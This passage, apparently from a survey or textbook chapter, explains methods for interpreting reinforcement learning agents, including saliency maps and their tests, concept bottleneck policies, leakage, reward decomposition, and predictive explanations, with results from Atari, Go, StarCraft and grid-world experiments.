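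By 2019, researchers were using such maps to make broad claims about agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers. Forty went beyond where the agent was focusing to explain its behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues proposed restating each claim in a falsifiable form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then tested three such claims by changing the game state in versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them move objects or alter the score.

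In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map was bright around it, suggesting that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, the brightness faded if the wall moved one way and grew if it moved the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location at least as much as on the tunnel itself.

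In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was almost always bright on the attention map. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, mostly because it died early, so the map correctly marked the score as important. But the score's brightness hardly changed in any of the four cases and did not indicate which change would harm performance most. The third claim, which seemed clear from watching, was that enemies become brighter as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness had no consistent relation, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

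These experiments tested three kinds of after-the-fact map on one type of agent, which had no memory, and did not test built-in attention. However, the inference that failed was from a bright patch to a concept, and people make the same inference when they call a patch a trip-wire. Moving the bullets and the ship in Space Invaders would be a comparable test.

### Editing the network behind the map

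In 2020, another group tested its maps by changing the network instead of the game. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin in a newly generated level each time. The researchers used attribution to split the output of the value function, roughly the agent's estimated chance of getting the coin, into contributions from individual activations. They grouped the contributions from the third convolutional layer into a few features, each a direction in the layer's activations, and found features for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. Coloured patches on the screen showed where each feature raised or lowered the estimate.

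If the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to detect buzzsaws, removing the feature should make the agent run into them but have little other effect on its behavior. The researchers edited the next layer's weights to ignore the feature's direction and tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Lost to buzzsaws | Lost to left-moving enemies | Lost to right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
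| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Both edits had the intended effect. The rise for right-moving enemies may have occurred because enemies can turn round. But the edited agent was only partly blind to buzzsaws. It lost fewer levels to them than the original agent did when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, which was 32.20%. The agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map did not show, just as the maze agent had undiscovered cheese circuits.

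Training on more varied levels made the features easier to interpret. With 100 fixed levels, two researchers judged 4 to 53% of the features interpretable, depending on the rater and the training run. With 100,000 levels, they judged 70 to 96% interpretable. The researchers call these ratings illustrative because the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

### Measuring attention over training

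More recent work builds the behavioural check into the method. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) cite the 2019 critique and accept that a map alone cannot show that a policy uses a feature. They add up the saliency on each object, average it over a fixed set of 50 frames, and repeat this throughout training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the result must come from changes in the network's weights.

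In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended training with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, and agents trained with A2C and PPO with about 20%. To test whether this difference reflected what the agents relied on, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, and the others were unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above, which had little saliency, harmed none of the agents. The bricks therefore mattered to some agents and not others, a difference that could not be seen from their scores in the unaltered game. The test does not show what the agents used the bricks for. The DQN and QR-DQN agents may have aimed at the bricks, or may have failed to recognise a screen in unfamiliar colours.

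The method also revealed an unintended effect of the reward. In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, agents kept some saliency on that ball. When they could reach only one of the two, they mostly chose the rewarded ball but sometimes went for the other. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences, and three other ways of computing the maps produced the same saliency pattern.

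## Policies that decide from named concepts

In a policy with a concept bottleneck, the action depends only on named variables such as "ball above paddle", so people can read some of what the agent worked out from its input. An attention map can show that the agent used the area around the ball, but not what it worked out from that area. When the agent makes a bad move, people can check whether a concept had the wrong value or whether the policy used a correct value badly. Probes can also find concepts in ordinary networks, but the action may not depend on them.

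### Two functions, trained in sequence or jointly

The designer splits the policy into two functions. The concept predictor g turns an observation s into concept values c, and the action selector f turns those values into an action a:

c = g(s)

a = f(c)

In the video game Pong, for example, g might turn the picture into "ball above paddle: yes" and "ball approaching: yes", and f might then move the paddle up. A person who notices a wrong value from g can overwrite it and run f again.

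To train g, the designer needs observations labelled with the correct concept values. For a yes/no concept, the usual concept loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that g assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.5 gives 0.69. For a concept with a continuous value, such as a distance, the loss is the squared error. The action selector has a separate loss from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

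In sequential training, the designer first trains g on the labels, then freezes it and trains f on its outputs. Each problem is simpler than the whole, and the rewards never affect what g computes. However, f has to cope with any errors that g makes. In joint training, the designer minimises both losses at once:

L = L_action + β × L_concept

The number β sets how much the labels count. In joint training, the action loss also adjusts the weights of g, which adapts g to the task but may lead it to encode information in the concept values that the concepts' names do not cover.

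### SCoBots: from objects to a decision tree

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which play Atari games and choose each action in three steps.

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
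2. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to these properties. It computes, for instance, an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. People write the formulas, so they know what each output means.
3. An action selector chooses the action from the relations. The researchers first train a small neural network for this step, then use a method called VIPER to fit a decision tree to the network's choices. The tree replaces the network.

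In one Skiing position, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A person can follow the whole decision as a short series of such comparisons.

The relations matter because each branch of a tree compares one number with a threshold. A tree that receives the heights of the ball and the paddle separately needs many branches to determine which is higher, but only one if it receives the difference. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree agents did worse on six of nine games. Agents that kept the neural network did clearly worse on only one, since a network can compute the differences itself.

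On all nine games, SCoBots scored at least as well as networks that play from the image, and slightly better on five. The comparison favours SCoBots in some ways, because their object extractor read almost perfect positions from the game's memory and the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant. In Skiing, the researchers also added rewards for approaching the flags and for speed. With this help the SCoBot reached human scores, while the image-based agent and the SCoBot without help did worse than random play.

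### How the tree exposed a shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The SCoBot's tree relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent's program makes it follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

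Suppose the tree's rule is to move the agent's paddle up whenever the opponent's paddle is more than 5 pixels higher. With the ball at height 100, the opponent at 98 and the agent at 80, the rule correctly moves the agent up. If the opponent stops at height 40 after its shot, the rule sends the agent down while the ball stays at 100.

To test the finding, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the image-based networks, trained on the normal game, dropped to the level of random play. For the image-based networks, this is weaker evidence of the same shortcut, because a missing paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They concluded from the two versions that the image-based networks' importance maps had been misleading.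 Those maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like a sensible basis for playing.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, beating the opponent with steep shots that are hard to catch. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports correcting misaligned behaviour on Atari games, but by editing the tree programs themselves.

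Sometimes the fault lies in the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but agents learn to punch monkeys on the bottom floor because that earns more points. The researchers defined an additional reward from one of the named relations, the distance to the joey, and with it the agent completed the level.

### When the agent must find the objects itself

No one can read the objects from memory outside a game emulator, so *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) replaces the memory readings with an object detector trained without labels. It also replaces the tree with if-then rules that vote on the action. The table gives average scores for the settings in which the complete system did best. Random play scores −20.7 on Pong and 0.1 on Boxing.

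| Source of the objects | Action selector | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned detector | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None, plays from the image | Neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

On Boxing, most of the loss came from the detector. Replacing the network with rules lowered the score by less than 2 points when the object data was accurate, but replacing the memory readings with the detector lowered it by 28 even when the network was kept. On Pong, the rules lowered the score more than the detector did. These averages come from only five test episodes each, and other settings gave very different results. For example, the complete system scored −7.6 on Pong without concept pruning.

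Some errors do little harm. When Delfosse and colleagues made their extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions, agents with neural action selectors still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo. The learned detector made more systematic mistakes, such as classifying many trees in Skiing as the player.

### Overriding and removing concepts

A bottleneck makes it easy to test what a concept does, because the experimenter can change its value and recompute the action. Pravetz did this in *Prism* (2026) with agents that play Go on a 7-by-7 board. The concepts are numbered, unnamed groups of positions. Pravetz trained an ordinary agent, froze the part of its network that processes the board, and collected the 128 numbers that this part produces for each position. A clustering algorithm sorted the positions into 64 groups by the similarity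 of these numbers. Pravetz then trained a new policy that receives only the group's number. It won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

In the override test, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the concept in each with five others in turn, making 2,500 overrides. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of them. This confirms that different concepts often lead to different moves, but the test could hardly have shown that concepts have no effect, because the policy has only the concept and the rules on legal moves to act on.

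The removal test was more informative. Whenever a given concept came up, Pravetz replaced the agent's move with a random legal one and counted wins over 500 games. Without replacements, the agent won every game. The last column divides the drop in wins by how often the concept came up.

| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves | Points lost per 1% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
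| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 3.1 |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 0.3 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 1.5 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 1.6 |

C47 came up more than twice as often as C16, but random moves in its positions lost only 9.4 points, compared with 48.2 for C16. The loss depends on how much the move matters in a position, which frequency doesn't measure. C47 might cover positions in which many moves are equally good, or in which the game is already decided, but the experiment does not show which. Someone who used frequency to decide which concept to study first would have picked the wrong one.

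The size of these losses may be misleading. Pravetz describes 51.8% as close to the level of a random agent, but a random agent wins only 3.5% of its games. The opponent is also easy to exploit on such a small board. One of the agents won 98% of its games even though its network put every position into the same group, and a policy that always preferred the same action won 97.2%. The win rate is therefore a poor measure of Go strategy, and C16 may matter because it supports a trick that works against GnuGo.

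A name given to C16 would not be safe to reuse either. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the groupings agreed at only 0.214 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is what chance would produce. On Breakout, the original agent earned 15.1 points per life, while the policy with the bottleneck earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes this failure to clusters that group frames that look alike but need opposite moves because the ball is travelling in different directions.

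### Choosing the concepts

The Breakout result is an extreme case of a general problem. If two situations have the same concept values, the policy has to treat them alike, so the concepts must separate situations that require different actions. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) use this requirement to choose concepts from a list of candidates.

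They illustrate it with an agent on a loop of four places, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in place 1 or 3, and 0 for steps it begins in place 2 or 4. The designer can give it only one concept.

With the concept "the number is even", the agent can stay in odd places and move away from even ones, which is the best possible policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth 10 from an odd place and 9 from an even one, an average of 9.5. With the concept "the number is divisible by 3", the agent can recognise only place 3 and has to use the same action in the other three. Its best policy is then to move right until it reaches place 3. The average falls to 9.1 because the agent leaves place 1, where it could have stayed and earned a reward at every step.

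To measure how badly a concept set merges situations, Raman and colleagues compare the action values of two states:

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest D among pairs of states that have the same concept values. For "even" it is 0, because places 1 and 3 offer exactly the same prospects, as do places 2 and 4. For "divisible by 3" it is 1.9, because the agent cannot tell place 1, where staying is worth 10, from place 2, where staying is worth 8.1. The loss in value from any starting state is then at most

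2ε / (1 − γ)²

The bound is loose. In this example it permits a loss of 380, although no policy can earn more than 10. It is more useful as a reason to keep ε small than as a prediction of performance.

The Decision-Relevant Selection algorithm takes Q-values from a trained policy and samples states from its runs. It then searches for the set of k concepts that gives the smallest total D between states with the same concept values. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the original policy acts differently.

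Raman and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including a simulator in which the agent chooses insulin doses. They had it select a quarter of the candidate concepts and compared it with random choice and two simple selection rules. With perfect concept predictors, it beat the best alternative by 159% on a pole-balancing task, 44% on the insulin task, 28% on a grid puzzle and 5% on Boxing, but did poorly on Pong. With learned predictors, it was the best or close to the best in every environment where it was tested.

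The choice of concepts also affected how much human corrections helped. The researchers weakened the agents and then corrected a random half of their concept values during play. Agents with concepts chosen by the method earned the highest reward after the corrections, with an advantage that ranged from 0.5% on Boxing to 87% on the grid puzzle.

### What labels cost

Labelling concepts takes little work in games, because a program can read the ball's position from memory and label every frame automatically. With real images, people usually have to do it. Labelling 10,000 images for 12 concepts at two seconds per answer would take about 67 hours. Labels from early training may also represent later play poorly, since an agent reaches new situations as it improves.

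Selecting fewer concepts removes only part of this labelling work, because the algorithm needs the value of every candidate concept on the sampled states before it can discard any. After that, people label only the chosen concepts. On a standard set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, researchers usually use 112 hand-picked ones. Raman and colleagues' method selected 80 and came within 0.6% of the accuracy achieved with those 112.

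Labels also have to be good enough to train accurate predictors. On the pole-balancing task, where rewards run from 0 to 100, the agent scored at most 43 with 85% accurate predictors, no matter how many concepts it had. With 95% accuracy and three concepts, it reached 77. On Pong and the insulin task, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal performance.

### Performance compared with unconstrained policies

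Several of these agents match unconstrained networks, but usually under favourable conditions. SCoBots had near-perfect object positions, and the Go agent played a weak opponent. The results with learned detectors and on Breakout show how much performance can drop when the concepts are inaccurate or omit something the task requires. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares several kinds of readable policy and finds that greater interpretability does not always reduce reward and sometimes increases it. No kind offered the best trade-off between interpretability and reward on every task, so a designer has to compare them on the intended task.

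Designers can also restrict the form of the action selector and leave the choice of features open. A linear policy computes its action as a weighted sum of the features, so people can see how much each one contributed, but it is too simple for hard tasks. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, propose the HyperCombinator, a neural network that expresses a small number of linear sub-policies, and the designer controls how many. A policy for balancing a pole might have one sub-policy that makes small corrections near the upright position and another that pushes hard when the pole is falling. Many ordinary networks are also piecewise linear, but they have far too many pieces to inspect. Wabartha and Pineau report a trade-off between interpretability and performance on control and navigation tasks. The weights explain a decision only if the features have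 a clear meaning, and people also need to know why the network used that sub-policy.

### Leakage

Suppose a Pong agent has a single concept, "ball above paddle", and the predictor gives it a value between 0 and 1. Anything over 0.5 means yes. To play well, the agent also needs to know whether the ball is rising or falling, for which there is no concept. Joint training could produce these values:

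| Ball | Concept value | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Above, rising | 0.99 | above |
| Above, falling | 0.97 | above |
| Below, rising | 0.03 | below |
| Below, falling | 0.01 | below |

The concept is correct every time, and the average concept loss is only 0.02. But the action selector can extract the ball's direction from the second decimal place of the concept's predicted value. Because of this leakage, people who see only "above" would miss half of what the agent acts on.

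Leakage also spoils corrections. If the ball is above the paddle and falling but the predictor wrongly outputs 0.01, a person might correct the concept to "above" by entering a typical high value, 0.99. The action selector would then also receive the false information that the ball is rising, which the person did not intend.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard training method encourages variables to carry information beyond their named concepts. The concept loss requires each variable to contain its concept but doesn't penalize anything else it contains. A single variable could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. If the named concepts are not sufficient for the task, joint training rewards the network for adding the missing information.

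Their remedy is a penalty on information that the concept does not account for. Let z_j be the value of the jth concept variable before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The designer sets a fixed target t for each possible label, +3 for yes and −3 for no, and adds a third term to the loss:

L = L_task + β × L_concept + γ × Σ_j ½ (z_j − t(c_j))²

In the Pong example, the values 0.99 and 0.97 correspond to z = 4.6 and z = 3.5. The penalty is smallest when both z values equal 3, which removes the difference that revealed the ball's direction. During training, the method also adds random noise to each z, which makes small remaining differences hard to use. The number γ sets how strictly the penalty applies.

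Almudévar and colleagues tested this on image classification, not on policies. They deliberately left some relevant facts out of the concepts and measured how much the concept variables revealed about those facts beyond what the concept labels implied. On images of objects held by a robot arm, the standard bottleneck removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted fact, compared with 35.0% for a network without a bottleneck. With a strong penalty, the bottleneck removed none of the uncertainty, and accuracy at naming the object's shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, so the standard model had relied on leaked information for most of its accuracy. Similar scores for a constrained and an unconstrained model can therefore be a sign of leakage.

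The penalty did not always work so well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even the strong version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. On the bird photographs, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 77.6% to 73.5%. The networks also retained information irrelevant to the task. On the robot-arm images, the standard bottleneck removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about one irrelevant fact. Sequential training does not reward leakage, but this result suggests some extra information may remain anyway.

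A simpler safeguard is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the action selector receives it, so 0.99 and 0.97 both become 1. Raman and colleagues define their policies on such rounded values. SCoBots compute their relations with fixed formulas, so training cannot encode extra information in the decimals. A correct concept value can still carry information about something else. In Pong, the opponent's height was correct but also revealed the ball's position. The penalty would not remove this information, because it comes from the concept itself.

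### Learning concepts without labels

Some researchers let the network learn its own concepts and try to keep them meaningful by tying them to what the agent observes. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to teams of agents that each see only part of the game. Each agent summarises what it has seen and done so far and turns the summary into a fixed number of concept slots. A slot contains two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", mixed according to an estimated probability. The agent computes the values of its actions as a weighted sum of its own slots, and the other agents' slots affect only the weights.

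Without a further constraint, training could turn the slots into arbitrary codes. Sun and colleagues therefore train a decoder to reconstruct each agent's observation from its concepts, and add the squared reconstruction error to the loss. They also train a second network to reconstruct the full game state from all the agents' concepts, and they train everything jointly.

The system did better than established methods on several hard battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Removing the decoder had little effect on one battle but clearly hurt performance on another, where the researchers think the decoder keeps the concepts stable. Performance on a complex battle dropped sharply with 8 slots, while 24 slots gave more robust results.

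The researchers assign meanings to the slots after training. They measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular enemy, and match every part to one slot. In one recorded battle, a slot matched to an enemy unit became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack.

This evidence supports the labels only weakly. The matching always assigns a concept to each part of the observation, even if that concept also encodes several other parts. It also measures the effect on the decoder, which does not choose the actions. The reconstruction loss works against the remedy for leakage, because it rewards concepts for holding more information about the observation. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, models that similarly gave each concept a pair of lists leaked more than unconstrained networks on some image sets, including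 the robot-arm images (43.2% compared with 35.0%). Overriding the slot for the enemy unit and checking whether the team changed its target would test the name more directly.

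## Outputs that state what the agent expects

The concepts in a bottleneck mostly describe the agent's present situation. Designers can also give a policy outputs that predict what will follow each action, such as a crash, a safe landing or a visit to a particular square. People can then compare the chosen action with a rejected one and see which predicted consequences differ. The agent "expects" these consequences only in the sense that training has fitted its outputs to later events. Whether the comparison explains the choice depends on how the agent uses the predictions, and some agents do not use them.

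### Splitting an action's value by kind of reward

A racing agent may swerve because swerving has the highest Q-value, the expected sum of discounted rewards. That single number does not show whether the swerve takes the car closer to the finish or away from an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named kinds and learn a separate value for each. For each kind of reward c:

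R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent adds up the parts for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The parts are therefore in-path readouts, usually shown as a row of bars for each action.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of each kind and reaches state s′. It first finds the next action with the highest total value:

a⁺ = argmax over a′ of Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

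It then updates every part using that same action:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

All parts have to share a⁺ because the agent can follow only one course of action. Suppose going left from s′ earns 10 in gold, going up earns 15 in treasure, and either move ends the game. The best action overall is up, so the gold part should be 0 and the treasure part 15. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), lets each part use its own best next action. The gold part then becomes 10 and the treasure part stays 15, for a total of 25, which no sequence of moves can earn.

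Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this error in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. With the shared action, the agent learned the best route, and its parts almost matched the exact values. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so every other action had an extra predicted reward for gold that the agent never collected. Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that the shared-action rule converges to the correct parts when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

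### The minimal sufficient explanation

With many kinds of reward, a full set of bars is hard to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages of the chosen action. In this invented example, a driving agent chooses between two actions:

| | Progress | Crash risk | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
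| Action B | 8 | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| A minus B | −2 | +5 | −1 | 2 |

The agent chooses A, which scores 2 higher overall. Slower progress and higher fuel use count against A by a total of 3, but its advantage on the crash term is 5. Since that advantage alone outweighs both disadvantages, the minimal sufficient explanation contains only crash risk.

If the designer had split crash risk into collisions and skids, with an advantage of 2.5 for each, neither alone would outweigh the total disadvantage of 3, so the explanation would need both. Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set to show why every listed advantage is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that would together outweigh the listed advantages if the weakest one were removed. Here, removing one advantage would leave 2.5, so the second set has to contain both progress and fuel.

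In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, the bars helped the researchers find problems in training. Designers often add shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide learning. Close to the landing pad, where the risk of crashing should have mattered most, the shaping rewards for speed and distance decided the agent's choice. The bars of an HRA agent also showed large positive values for a reward that could only be negative. The researchers traced these to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. A single Q-value would probably have hidden the wrong sign.

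### What people learned from reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation and described how the agent worked at the end.

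Participants who saw bars gave better descriptions than those who did not (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086), and only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. No group's predictions improved during the session. At one decision, everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they underestimated how much the agent's own health mattered. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants who saw both said they had too much information to work through.

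The bars also exposed a flaw. They showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative. The cause was the training algorithm, SARSA, which updates each part using the action the agent actually takes next. During training the agent sometimes explored by acting at random, and some of those actions hit friends. The bars therefore included penalties from exploration, even though the agent the participants watched no longer explored. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent did use these values to choose its actions, but they were still misleading about its future.

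*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a second pair of studies, in which participants had to work out what different agents preferred. One study used driving agents trained with different rewards for speed, lane changes and keeping right, and the other used Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards for pills and ghosts. After screening, 127 people judged the driving agents and 159 judged the Pac-Man agents. Some saw short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. In both studies, the bars significantly improved participants' answers, but they did not make people more confident or satisfied than the videos did.

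These agents used the HRA rule, which Juozapaitis and colleagues consider unsound. The bars could still reveal the agents' preferences, because the agents chose actions based on the sum of the bars. But each bar was calculated as if the agent would go on to pursue only that reward, so the study does not show that the bars correctly predicted the rewards the agents would receive. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which combines reward bars with the outcomes of alternative actions, also asked participants to identify agents' preferences.

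Knowing an agent's preferences may not be enough to make good decisions about it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a different kind of explanation by showing participants game images altered so that the agent would have acted differently. The images helped participants recognise the agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a task.

### Computing action values from predicted features

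Reward bars can show only what the reward function distinguishes. If a game pays 1 for winning and 0 for losing, there is nothing to split. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let the designer choose other features of the future, such as damage to a base or time spent in a danger zone. One network predicts the discounted sum of each feature if the agent takes an action and then follows its own policy. A second network, C, turns these predictions P into the action's value:

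Q(s, a) = C(P₁(s, a), …, P_n(s, a))

The agent takes the action with the highest Q, so its choice depends on the predictions. The predictions are also circular, because they describe a policy that depends on them. During training, the target for each prediction is the feature's current value plus γ times the prediction for the next state and the action with the highest Q there. The target for Q has the same form but uses the reward. Errors in Q update only C, not the prediction network. Training for reward therefore does not push extra information into the predictions, whereas joint training can do so in a concept bottleneck.

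When C is a neural network, the effect of one prediction can depend on the others. Lin and colleagues handle this with integrated gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's and averages how sensitive C is to each prediction along the way. In an invented example, C multiplies the number of units that reach a base by the damage each one does:

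| | Units | Damage per unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Rejected action | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Average sensitivity | 3 | 2 | |
| Contribution | +6 | −4 | +2 |

The contributions add up exactly to the difference in value, so they explain the whole preference. If there are many features, the minimal sufficient explanation can identify the decisive ones.

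Lin and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II, averaging results over 10 training runs per game. On the first two, the agents did as well as standard ones. In Tug of War, the agent with 17 features won nearly 100% of its games against a fairly strong opponent. A network of the same shape, with 17 unnamed numbers in place of the predictions, consistently failed to learn, so training the narrow layer to predict features helped the agent learn this game. In all three games, the researchers ran the agents at the end of training, compared the predictions with what happened, and found small errors.

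Some explanations matched common sense, while others exposed mistakes. When the cart was close to the right edge, the agent pushed left because of the edge. In the mirror-image position, close to the left edge, it still pushed left, and the explanation showed that it gave more weight to the pole's angle. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent needed more training on the left side of the track.

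In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it hardly defended its bottom lane. Its predictions correctly showed that a stronger defence would protect the lane, but the agent gave more weight to the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane. The researchers think it did so because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. They chose these examples themselves and left user studies for later work.

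### Maps of expected states

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record where the agent expects to go. For each state and action, their belief map H lists every later state and action with its expected number of visits, discounted by γ. The agent learns H alongside Q with almost the same rule:

H(s, a) ← (1 − α) H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺)]

The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. It appears where the reward would be in the rule for Q. Multiplying every entry of H(s, a) by the reward at that entry and adding up the products gives Q(s, a). Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training if the agent stores Q and H in tables that start at zero.

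They argue that nobody can recover such a map from the Q-values alone. In their example, the agent starts in s0 and can go up to s1 or down to s2. The best next move from either state earns 2, so both first moves are worth 2, and the value of s0 alone doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. The example also shows a limit of their consistency check, since a map that wrongly showed the lower route for the upper move would also add up to 2 and pass. The map is trustworthy mainly because it learns from the same experiences as Q, with matching updates.

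Yau and colleagues tried the method on blackjack, Cart Pole and a game in which a taxi fetches a passenger. After 500,000 hands of blackjack, the map for a hand worth 10 showed the agent drawing cards until it had a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as 10. Another agent, trained on a small fixed set of hands, stopped drawing too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. In the taxi game, the maps for the two best actions showed two equally good routes.

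The agent chooses its actions from Q and does not use the belief map. Yau and colleagues say they do not try to explain the computations that produce the Q-values. In the neural version, a separate network learns the map, and the consistency proof no longer applies. Yau and colleagues warn that people could infer the wrong intention from such a map and make harmful corrections to the agent. They evaluated the maps by inspecting examples and checking the sums, but did not test whether the maps helped users.

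People with a simulator can instead run the trained agent forward and record what happens, as *TalkToAgent* (2025) does. Its language model rewrites the reward function's code to return separate components, and the system then shows how much of each component the simulation predicts and when. These predictions describe the simulated future, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

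### Agents that answer questions

*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) tests Query-Conditioned Deterministic Inference Networks (QDIN) on grid worlds of up to 32 by 32 squares. A user can ask the network which squares the agent could reach within a given number of steps, how far away a goal is, or which of two goals is better. The network combines an encoding of the question with an encoding of the state and passes the result to a part designed for that kind of question. Choosing an action is another kind of question, with its own part.

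Zakershahrak compared three ways of training the network. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and true sets of reachable squares (their intersection divided by their union), the average error in predicted distances, and the return, which measures how well the agent plays.

| Training | Reachability overlap | Distance error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 0.89 |
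| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.82 |

Trained only on questions, the network answered those about reachability almost perfectly but played badly. Zakershahrak infers that knowledge and control need different internal representations. A simpler explanation is that this version had no reward-based training, so the part that chooses actions had little chance to learn. The results still show that an agent can answer accurately without acting on its answers.

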